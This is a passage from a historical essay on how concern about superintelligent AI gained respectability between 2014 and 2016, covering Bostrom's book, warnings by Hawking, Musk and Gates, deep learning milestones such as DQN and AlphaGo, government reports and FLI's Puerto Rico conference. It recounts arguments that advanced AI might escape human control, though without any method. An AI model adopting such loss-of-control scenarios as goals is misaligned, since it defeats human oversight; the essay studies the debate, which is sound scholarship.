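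Remarks about religion and fiction concern where a belief came from, not whether it is true. Feigenbaum's objection is more substantial, and Russell answered it with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about timing, though one could collect as many stories about breakthroughs that never arrived. Russell added that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Etzioni wanted the other side to provide the proof. He granted that the field must one day face these questions, but said he was a scientist and wanted to see evidence. They differed mainly about how soon the machines might come and who bore the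 burden of proof, and a philosopher's book could do little to settle either point.

A few senior figures in AI did support Bostrom. NHBS's page for the book quotes Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of the field at Stanford, who thought every intelligent person should read it. But publishers and booksellers choose such quotations to sell copies, and Khatchadourian reported in 2015 that the book had also helped to create a polarised atmosphere in which it was difficult to take a middle position publicly. The book may have made it harder for mildly worried researchers to speak if they didn't want to be associated with talk of extinction.

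### The people who spoke first

Russell and Hawking had both taken up AI risk before the book was published. Russell spoke at the Oxford meeting ten months earlier, and the article he wrote with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek was out by April 2014. Doof Media's reviewer nonetheless lists both men among the people the book influenced to start talking about AI safety, an example of how people tend to credit the best-known cause.

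Bostrom may have influenced some of them anyway. His manuscript had circulated for more than three years, he had published the main theses in 2012, and Tegmark had written a paper with him for *Nature* in 2005. The four scientists also named FHI as one of the few places doing serious work. If Bostrom's papers, talks and drafts had already reached the people who mattered most, his work as a whole deserves more credit than the book's publication, and Russell and Tegmark might have acted much the same if the book had come out a year or two later.

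The delay might have mattered more to readers outside that circle, who met the book when the subject was already in the news. Stephen Hawking had asked the public to take the same danger seriously about ten weeks before *Superintelligence* reached British bookshops, and about six months after Barrat's book came out.

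## Did famous endorsers help?

Russell was the only AI researcher among the four scientists who wrote the April 2014 article. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists, and The Independent put Hawking's name in the headline. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake ever" (quoted in Pueyo's chronology). They also wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

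Over the next nine months three very famous men said similar things in fewer words. Musk's tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons came in August. In October he told an audience at MIT that, if he had to guess, AI was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat, and he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". On 2 December Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The interview was about the new predictive-text system that helped him communicate, but papers on AI policy were still citing his warning years later. The Lisbon Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), a discussion paper for a policy round table, opens with it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that international law obliges states to regulate AI, cites a newspaper report of it.

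Gates was more careful. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) quotes him as saying he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well", and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later. He also said that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were not concerned. His mention of Musk is slight evidence for a respectability cascade, though Gates had so little to lose that he hardly needed someone else to speak first.

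Apart from the April article, these remarks gave the public a conclusion without the reasoning. After Musk warned a 2017 meeting of US state governors that AI was an existential risk, the philosopher Don Howard complained in *Apocalyptomania* about the missing reasoning. Howard had to reconstruct the argument himself, and his version was that super-smart machines would decide to keep people as pets or exterminate them as a threat. Omohundro and Bostrom had instead argued that a machine might harm people as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. Someone who knew only the headlines could easily reject Howard's version and mistakenly think he had answered Bostrom.

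### The reply that real experts disagreed

The effect on the press is the easiest to see, because the names are in the headlines. But journalists soon noticed that Hawking, Musk and Gates did not do AI research, and wrote about that too. "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better", in *Popular Science*, said that genuine AI researchers were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them". The website Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. According to the profile, you could practically hear him facepalming when Musk or Hawking talked about AI wiping out the human race.

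Ng also supplied the best-known line of the backlash when he compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars could become overcrowded only after a long series of inventions, and people could deal with the crowding then. The comparison holds only if dangerous AI would arrive as slowly and visibly as overcrowding does. Bostrom worried that machines could go from harmless to uncontrollable faster than anyone could respond, and Ng's joke contains no argument against that possibility.

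Some researchers also feared for their field. Twice, in the mid-1970s and around 1990, funders had lost faith in AI after extravagant promises, leading to what researchers call AI winters. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, counted more, writing in 2013 that "hype killed AI four times in the last five decades". A warning that AI could end humanity is also hype in a sense, since it implies that AI will soon become enormously powerful. An article in Slate argued that the problem needed sober collaboration between scientists and policymakers, and that talk of demons might get in the way. So the celebrities may have made some AI researchers more hostile to the subject than they had been when they could ignore it.

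### The insider

Russell was harder to dismiss than the famous outsiders because about 1,200 universities used his textbook and he had raised the danger before any of them, on a panel at the 2013 IJCAI conference. On his website he presented it as a normal concern for the profession. He wrote that fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field, and that control and safety would inevitably become just as central to AI.

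Russell also had access to conversations that Hawking and Musk did not. He reported that senior people in AI who had never expressed any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". This is about the most direct testimony there is for pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, but it is still weak evidence. Russell doesn't say how many people he means, and colleagues may agree more readily with an eminent man in conversation than in a secret ballot. Some may also have started worrying only after they saw the news.

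Many deep-learning researchers still discounted Russell, partly because of an old division in the field. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logic, while neural networks learn from examples. The sociologist Vassilis Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, describes how symbolic researchers looked down on neural networks as advanced statistics. After 2012 neural networks were overtaking symbolic AI, and some of the people who built them dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", a nickname for the symbolic approach, and saw his famous textbook as a sign that he belonged to the past.

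This was unfair, since the book also covers probability and machine learning. Belonging to the symbolic camp wouldn't explain Russell's opinion anyway, because by Galanos's account symbolic researchers often criticised talk of existential risk. Deep-learning researchers had a simpler motive for not listening. After years as underdogs they had methods that worked, and few people in that position want to hear that their success might be dangerous. Reporters looking for an expert tended to ask LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures in deep learning, who all played the danger down. Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds, and both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

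Galanos is suspicious of Russell's alliance with Hawking because it fits a pattern in which a famous non-specialist comments on AI with the support of a few technical people, some of whom are eager to share the fame. But Hawking could attract readers to their article and Russell could make sure it made sense, so each had an honest reason to want the other's name on it.

### Alexander's list

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post from May 2015, Scott Alexander recalled how the objections had changed. In about 2007, most people told him to come back when somebody besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk voiced concern, people said instead that no real expert believed in it. Alexander was sympathetic to the concern and was summarising years of argument as a joke, but the articles he quotes do make the second objection. If he is right about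 the first, the famous endorsers made it much harder to say that only cranks were worried.

He answered the new objection with a list of prestigious AI researchers who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or about a "singularity" in the near future, the point at which machines become intelligent enough to transform the world beyond recognition. He found ten living researchers, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Besides Russell and Omohundro, the ten included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and David McAllester, a Chicago professor who thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called this "incredibly dangerous".

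The list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it is poor evidence of how many were. Alexander looked for people on one side, with help from members of MIRI and FLI, and didn't count researchers who disagreed or had said nothing. His criteria also let in people who expected superintelligence but didn't much fear it. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on programs that learn from rewards, said that AIs "will not be under our control" and wanted laws and institutions to make this turn out well. But he also thought it inevitable that conventional humans would matter less. When Alexander listed Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, he relied on Amazon's blurb for a book that hadn't come out yet.

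The list is more useful as evidence about timing, because several of the ten had taken the subject seriously long before Musk or Hawking mentioned it. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial, had done so since 2006. On his website he introduced his views almost apologetically, as a risk to his standing in "the proper scientific circles". Davison was not campaigning for anything, so his embarrassment is good evidence that the subject carried a stigma. The celebrities can't have given him the idea, but they did give journalists and bloggers a reason to look for people like him.

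Readers of the post argued about whom to trust. One suggested that people who believe in intelligent machines are more likely to go into AI, just as people who believe in life on Mars may be more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that anyone who dismisses insiders as biased and outsiders as ignorant can never trust anyone. Another reader answered, correctly, that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. The sceptics may also have been biased, since they had careers in AI and funding to protect.

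A survey would have settled more than rival lists could, although the results of later surveys depended heavily on the question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not", based on a poll of more than 4,000 researchers.

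Alexander thought that sceptics and believers barely differed. He concluded that both wanted a few bright people to start work and nobody to panic or ban anything, though he conceded that they disagreed seriously about how urgent the work was. LeCun, whom the press quoted as a leading sceptic, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it" and design precautions. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's research chief, thought the stakes high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small. Even very modest agreement can make a subject respectable, and LeCun accepted that somebody could reasonably work on AI risk.

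The publicity also seems to have affected teaching. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* quotes Musk and Gates before any AI researcher in its section on whether to worry about superintelligence. It then concludes that a singularity is probably a low-probability problem with extremely high stakes. The famous names apparently helped get the question taught, but the AI researchers who taught it still had their own opinion.

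### What reached governments

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) asked whether the warnings had influenced policy. Earlier research on expertise had mostly compared scientists with laypeople. Galanos added the "expanding expert", someone who uses prestige from one field to become a spokesperson in another. Hawking is the obvious example, but Galanos also applied the term to entrepreneurs such as Musk. Galanos followed their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018 and looked for traces of them in EU, UK and US government documents.

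Three of those documents appeared in October 2016: the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), a study for the European Parliament, and a report from a White House science and technology committee. All three called for close attention to the ethical and legal implications of AI. According to Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the comparison found that the drafters had consulted very few AI specialists, but that prestigious commentators with little or no expertise in AI had evidently influenced the documents' statements about existential harm. Hawking's name also appeared often in 2016 proposals for regulating AI and robots.

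This comparison can show that the statements came first and that the drafters knew about them, but finding out what the drafters would have written otherwise would take interviews with them or early versions of the texts. Galanos reports that Cath and colleagues compared the same three documents and thought the governments had probably prepared them independently, because AI itself was advancing. Galanos finds the coincidence suspicious and wonders whether there was a hidden common cause. The celebrities could be that cause, but so could AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol that March, or a widely cited Oxford study with alarming tables of the jobs that computers might take over. The documents also differed in their priorities: the American one emphasised cooperation between researchers and companies, the European one early regulation, and the British one coordination between regulators and industry.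 If Hawking and Musk had shaped the policies as well as the introductions, the documents would probably resemble each other more.

A policy paper could also quote a celebrity without agreeing with him. Right after quoting Hawking and Musk, the Lisbon Council paper asks whether such views are merely the "hype-filled concerns" of people raised on science fiction. An article on European robot rules from the World Economic Forum (2017) also cites Gates, but for his warning about lost jobs. Anyone counting famous names in policy papers would have to check why each was cited.

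The British records also qualify the claim that specialists were missing. In May 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took evidence from Stephen Muggleton, an AI researcher who appeared for the scientific society AAAI. In June it questioned Michael Osborne, a machine learning academic at Oxford, though he may have been there because he co-wrote the study on jobs. Their testimony doesn't prove that the committee listened to them. But FHI, FLI, the Cambridge centre and a fourth group had also submitted written evidence, so the case about AI risk could reach Parliament without going through the newspapers. Hawking's fame may still have helped those small institutes get a hearing.

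Specialists were partly responsible for their own absence. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, and found they acknowledged that AI researchers had little part in making policy but showed little desire for a larger one. It is also debatable whether they were the right experts. People who build AI know best what current systems can do, but nobody has experience of machines much more capable than people, and a good programmer may have no special insight into how such machines would behave. On the whole, Hawking and Musk probably helped to get AI risk mentioned in official documents sooner, but there is little sign that they changed what governments decided.

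### Bill Joy in 2000

Famous people had issued such warnings before, with much less effect. Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, wrote in the early 1950s that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, is a closer comparison. In April 2000 he published a long essay in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species, largely because their products could copy themselves out of control. He thought computers might be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030.

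Joy knew far more about computers than Hawking did, and newspapers around the world discussed his essay, but no research field devoted to controlling AI grew out of it. The Singularity Institute, founded the same year, stayed tiny and obscure. A widely covered warning from a celebrated technologist was therefore not enough to make AI risk respectable among researchers.

Several things were different in 2014. Joy was largely on his own, whereas Hawking, Musk and Gates spoke within a few months of one another and had the author of the standard textbook on their side. Joy also wanted scientists to give up some lines of research, so an AI researcher who agreed with him would have had to oppose her own work. Russell and Hawking asked for more research and named four institutes where some of it was already under way. Joy also divided his readers' attention among three technologies, and many people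 found nanotechnology the most novel and alarming of them.

We can't tell from one failed warning which of these differences mattered most, and AI itself had also changed. In 2000 the field's most famous achievement was Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion but could only play chess. By the time Hawking and his colleagues wrote their article, neural networks had become very good at recognising objects in photographs, and Google had just paid about $500 million for DeepMind, a company whose founders openly intended to build general intelligence.

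## Did progress in deep learning make the worry credible?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs had to name the object in each picture, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 the established methods got about 26 percent of the pictures wrong. A deep neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto got about 16 percent wrong, and within a few years the best networks got about 4 percent wrong, as Hinton recalled in *The meaning of AlphaGo, the AI program that beat a Go champ*, an interview with Maclean's. People get about 5 percent wrong, according to Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker.

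Hinton said that deep learning used versions of algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s, which had disappointed people because computers were too slow and data sets too small. Anyone who had assumed that human-level AI required a long series of new ideas now had to consider that some old ideas might work with enough hardware.

### Programs that act

The ImageNet network only labelled pictures, whereas the arguments about AI risk concern machines that pursue goals. In December 2013 DeepMind published a small working example of such a machine. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) set one program to learn seven old video games. It received the screen image, the score and a list of possible joystick moves, but not the rules.

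The program estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total future score it can expect if it makes move a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. If the estimates are right, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the moves a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. E means the average over whatever chance may do. During training the program repeatedly compares the two sides and adjusts its network to shrink the difference. It learns from a random sample of past moments rather than only the latest ones, because successive frames of a game are too alike to teach it much.

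Using the same network design and settings for every game, the program beat all earlier methods on six of the seven Atari games and a human expert on three. This was evidence that the approach could work beyond backgammon, where a similar program had reached superhuman level about 20 years before. Many researchers had concluded that it worked only in backgammon, because attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers had gone badly.

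Progress in deep learning also weakened a common reply to Bostrom. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Etzioni objects that the dystopian vision of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". His distinction fits the ImageNet network, which was good at its task but did nothing by itself. But the Atari program worked out its own moves, and its makers specified only that a higher score was better. It did not choose its goal, but the chess-playing robot in Omohundro's argument doesn't choose its goal either.

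The program was still very limited. Demis Hassabis admitted that DeepMind's system failed hopelessly at tasks that required long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a delayed reward. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls learning to choose actions directly from pixels a major achievement. But it notes that a few Atari games remained hard for programs to play well for a long time, and dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

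### What Google bought

Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. It did not disclose the price, but according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), a news agency story, press reports put it at $400 million to $500 million. For people who couldn't judge the Atari paper, the price was a simpler reason to think something had changed. The price was weaker evidence about general intelligence than it looked, because Google planned to put the team to work on its search engine and may have paid mainly for scarce engineers.

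The reported ethics board attracted as much comment as the money. DeepMind had made the board a condition of the sale, according to the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*. Khatchadourian writes that the company also ruled out using its work for espionage or defence. One machine learning researcher told a reporter at the time that the board smacked of self-aggrandisement and that the field was far from needing to worry about the ethics of AI.

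The board came from the concerns of DeepMind's founders, so it doesn't show that progress had alarmed Google. The founders had taken AI risk seriously for years, and Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference in 2011, before the ImageNet result. Deep learning gave them something that Google wanted badly enough to accept their terms. Progress may therefore have helped AI safety by giving money and influence to people who were already worried, without changing anybody's mind.

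### How AlphaGo won

Go is much harder to search than chess. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, while a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150. That gives roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves for chess and 10^360 for Go, so a computer can examine only a tiny fraction of either. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to choose which sequences to examine.

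A policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted correctly 57 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then improved by playing against previous versions of itself. A separate value network learned to estimate which side would win, using 30 million positions from such games.

Before each move, AlphaGo used these networks to search through many possible continuations, choosing at each step the move with the highest Q + u. Q was the average result of the continuations it had already tried through that move, and u was a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P was the probability the policy network gave the move and N was the number of times AlphaGo had tried it. AlphaGo therefore gave early trials to moves that would look natural to a strong player, but kept exploring them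 only if the results were good. It scored the position each continuation reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. After the search, it played the move it had explored most.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Hinton explained to Maclean's that its neural networks supplied intuitions about good moves, which people had thought computers couldn't have.

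Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed a victory like AlphaGo's over Fan Hui to be at least a decade away. This became a popular example of AI advancing faster than experts expected, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three works they cite date from 2000 and 2002, and anyone who said "at least a decade" then was right. The third is a magazine article from 2014, and Maclean's also mentions forecasts from that year. Hinton was surprised at the speed, but said he would have thought it just possible for an excellent team that pushed hard for a year. The forecasters may have failed to foresee the effort as much as the technology, since the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

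### What researchers said had changed

The best case for deep learning as a cause comes from comparing two meetings. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, brought AI researchers together at Asilomar and asked one group to consider the long-term dangers. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman, who helped run the group, recalled the mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic—it's not going to happen." In January 2015 the Puerto Rico conference led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI robust and beneficial. Khatchadourian points out that the field had gone through the deep learning revolution between the two meetings.

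Bostrom's book and the warnings from Hawking and Musk had also come in between, and the guests in Puerto Rico included legal scholars and members of the AI safety community as well as AI researchers. Knowing how the same researchers' opinions had changed would be more informative. Russell told Khatchadourian that among the contemporaries he had been talking to, "pretty much everyone sees examples of progress they just didn't expect". His example was a video of a four-legged robot that regains its balance after a kick, which is not obviously an achievement of deep learning.

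Tom Mitchell, who held a chair in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, had once thought that intelligence might need a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and another for faces, in which case human-level AI was very far away. But computer vision had turned out not to need them, he said, and he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes". This is about the clearest statement from a leading researcher that progress made human-level AI seem more feasible. But Mitchell was talking about whether people could build such a machine, and didn't say he had come to fear it.

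Tomaso Poggio of MIT had an even better reason to change his mind. In October 2014 he said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio dismissed the captions as automatic associations without understanding, though he conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing. Researchers surprised by a result can always decide that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought.

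The testimony quoted here supports the claim that progress weakened the objection that human-level AI was too remote to discuss, but nobody says that a particular result persuaded them that AI might escape human control. That objection had been a major reason for dismissing the worry in 2009. Without it, a researcher who doubted every step of Bostrom's argument might still agree that somebody should check it.

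### The dates

Most of what AlphaGo's success might seem to explain had already happened by January 2016. *Superintelligence* had been published, the famous endorsements made, the Puerto Rico conference held and FLI's first grants awarded. AlphaGo's victory can have contributed only to later growth, such as the Berkeley centre and the government reports of 2016, and people had probably begun planning some of that before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

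The ImageNet result, the Atari program and the sale of DeepMind all came before the April 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, so they could have influenced everything that followed. But the standing of AI risk hardly changed in the year and a half between the ImageNet result and the article, and Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which appeared in that period, made little difference. Deep learning seems to have enabled other causes to have an effect rather than triggering the change itself. *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial carried by The Stream, described this combination, saying that the old dread had "taken on new weight" because famous people were voicing it while Google and Microsoft invested heavily in AI.

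Deep learning may not even have been the progress that the April 2014 article's authors had most in mind. As recent landmarks they listed self-driving cars, digital assistants such as Siri, and a computer that had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*

### Deep Blue and Watson

IBM's Watson beat human quiz champions in 2011, and IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Neither victory made AI risk respectable, though the public could understand both at least as easily as an error rate on ImageNet.

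Deep Blue did frighten people. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wrote of "the terrors to come" and marvelled that the machine had played one game like a human, with "nuance and subtlety". Researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson. Deep Blue won by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and the Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* explains that its success was taken to show how little intelligence grandmaster chess requires. Its programmers had written its rules for judging a position by hand, so it offered no obvious way to build a program that could do anything else, and Khatchadourian writes that it could not have beaten a three-year-old at tic-tac-toe.

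Like Deep Blue, AlphaGo could play only one game, but its method was different. Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaGo looked at thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and that its networks learned through general-purpose techniques. Similar networks were already recognising faces and playing Atari games. A researcher could therefore see AlphaGo as another success for a method that might work on other problems, whereas Deep Blue could be seen as the end of a project.

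Watson is a closer comparison than Deep Blue, because it came only a year before the ImageNet result and dealt with ordinary language, which seems nearer to general intelligence than a board game does. IBM also committed more than a billion dollars to developing Watson and reorganised its business around such systems. A televised victory followed by heavy investment was therefore not enough to make researchers take AI risk seriously. But there was no *Superintelligence*, no warning from Hawking and no grant programme in 1997 or 2011, so the two cases can't show whether learning, the book or the endorsers made the difference.

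### What the newspapers printed

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) measured how The New York Times had covered AI since 1986. Fast and Horvitz collected more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to read each one and mark the hopes and fears it expressed. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. The subjects most closely linked with AI included "chess" in the late 1990s and "doomsday" in 2010–2015.

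Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, three years before the ImageNet result, so the timing does not fit that result well. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed early successes of neural networks with language and perception, and a front-page story about the 2009 Asilomar meeting. Horvitz had organised that meeting, so he was not a detached observer of its effects. Articles about AI were two to three times as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic throughout the 30 years of the study.

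The figures on loss of control are rough. The readers found only 231 mentions in the whole period, and a mention counted even if only one reader marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on another topic, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marks were mistaken. The figures are also yearly, so they can't separate the effects of the DeepMind sale in January 2014, Hawking's article in April and Musk's tweet in August.

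AlphaGo's match against Lee made the front page of The New York Times, as Curran, Sun and Hong (2020) note in their study of Chinese and American coverage. But this attention doesn't show that people feared AI. Bory's *Deep new* (2019) compares the stories told about Deep Blue and AlphaGo, and finds that DeepMind and the media presented the Go match as a cooperative and fruitful encounter between people and a new kind of machine.

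### The people closest to the progress

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, all played down the danger of AI during these years. They knew as well as anyone what the networks could do, so if progress in deep learning had made the worry credible, they should have been among the first to worry.

Researchers who were not worried mostly pointed to how much remained undone. In January 2016 Bengio said in an interview for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016) that people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He said that results that looked magical had come from years of small steps. Networks still needed people to label huge numbers of images, and they improved slowly, from millions of examples, and only at specialised tasks. He saw nothing in them like the self-improving machine of the AI risk literature. He also thought that a machine that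 could read a paragraph and answer any question about it was still far off. Language models now do this routinely, so he underestimated the pace of progress, though nobody could have proved that at the time.

Bengio was sceptical of the worry but thought that progress had caused it. He said people saw demonstrations of machines that could describe a picture in English, connected them with science fiction and became afraid. As a sceptic, he had no reason to make the worry seem better founded by tying it to real achievements, so his account is good evidence that the demonstrations mattered, at least to the public. But he also suggested that they frightened people partly because outsiders misunderstood them.

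Hinton accepted one of Bostrom's main premises, that people may be unable to control an AI more intelligent than they are, but he was relying on such an AI being decades away. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015 he told Bostrom that he expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070", and that he was hopeless about the outcome because governments would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research, and he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton replied that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

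After AlphaGo's victory he would no longer give a date. He told Maclean's that human-level abilities were more than five years away and that nobody could see further than that. The largest networks had about a billion connections, a million times fewer than the brain. He now compared AI to a backhoe, which can knock your head off if someone misuses it. The comparison leaves out the problem he had raised the year before, since a backhoe is not cleverer than its driver. In 2023, after changing his mind, he admitted to Ben Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence, so his earlier calm did not come from studying the argument and rejecting it.

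Experts in building neural networks may also have been less surprised by their success. Hinton had believed for decades that they would work, so he had much less reason to revise his expectations in 2012 than a colleague who had dismissed them.

By early 2016 Bengio seemed to have softened. In an interview, he agreed with Knight that it was important to think about the eventual consequences of AI. "We ought to be talking about these things," he said, though he was more worried about weapons, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. V_V, who posted *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* on the forum LessWrong, thought that Bengio had joined the public sceptics. But another reader compared the interview with press articles from a year earlier and saw significant progress. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, replied there that he had discussed the issue with Bengio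 several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue, as have Yann and Andrew", meaning LeCun and Ng.

Krueger was worried about AI himself and may have been quick to notice encouraging signs, but he had heard Bengio talk about it in private. The public record shows a smaller change, since Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* had already described Bengio in January 2015 as dealing with the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". Any change came before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and Krueger does not attribute it to any technical result.

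*Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), a blog post, points out that all three pioneers had also signed FLI's open letter in January 2015. Etzioni had signed too. According to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, Selman said that the letter was partly meant to calm the hysteria in the press, which may be one reason sceptics were willing to sign.

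## What did the Future of Life Institute's conferences add?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, and an open letter came out of it. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni signed the letter but seem not to have attended the conference. None of them is among the 79 people named in the group photograph on FLI's page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The conference could have raised the standing of AI risk through the guests, who heard the talks and met one another, or through the thousands of other people who saw only the letter and its signatures.

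A conference might persuade guests who arrive unconvinced, or it might only turn concern that some of them already feel into common knowledge. In both cases people leave saying things they did not say before, so we can't tell which happened without knowing what the guests thought when they arrived.

### Three days in Puerto Rico

Tegmark, FLI's president, traces the conference to a New Year's resolution. In the interview *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he recalled promising his wife on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix. One of his complaints was that AI safety needed to be more mainstream. The date can't be right, because his guests arrived the next day and FLI had existed since the previous year, so he probably made the promise a year earlier. In his book *Life 3.0*, quoted in SuperSummary's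 study guide of the same name, he wrote that he wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". He wanted people to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on research they could start at once.

The scientific organising committee had 11 members, and only Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson came from outside AI. The others included the three founders of DeepMind; Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the leading textbook; and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, which runs one of the field's main conferences. Horvitz and Selman, who had led the sceptical 2009 meeting at Asilomar, were also members. These names would have reassured a researcher who feared finding herself among cranks. Jaan Tallinn, FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge provided the money and organisational support.

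FLI did not publish its criteria for choosing guests. In FLI's annual review *2015*, Conn (2015) counts about 80 people and describes them as top AI researchers, industry leaders, and experts in economics, law and ethics. The ethicist Wendell Wallach said at a Carnegie Council (2018) event that FLI had brought together "all of the key leaders in the AI community", and that he was one of the few guests from outside it. Both claims are exaggerated. The three best-known figures in deep learning were missing from the photograph, roughly a quarter of the people in it belonged to FLI, FHI, MIRI or CSER, and economists and lawyers also attended.

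FLI admitted no journalists to the conference and barred anyone from sharing what a guest had said without that person's permission. It did not make the conference public until it was over, according to the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. Newspapers had spent the previous month reporting Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, so researchers had good reason to fear that a headline might exaggerate a tentative remark.

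The programme had five three-hour sessions. The first was an overview, with one talk each on law, economics, how people might create human-level AI, and AI's long-term future. Saturday afternoon was about jobs and economic growth. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Mitchell and the entrepreneur Dileep George discussed whether and when human-level AI might arrive. Speakers were asked to leave questions about machines' goals until four o'clock. Monday morning was about law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone.

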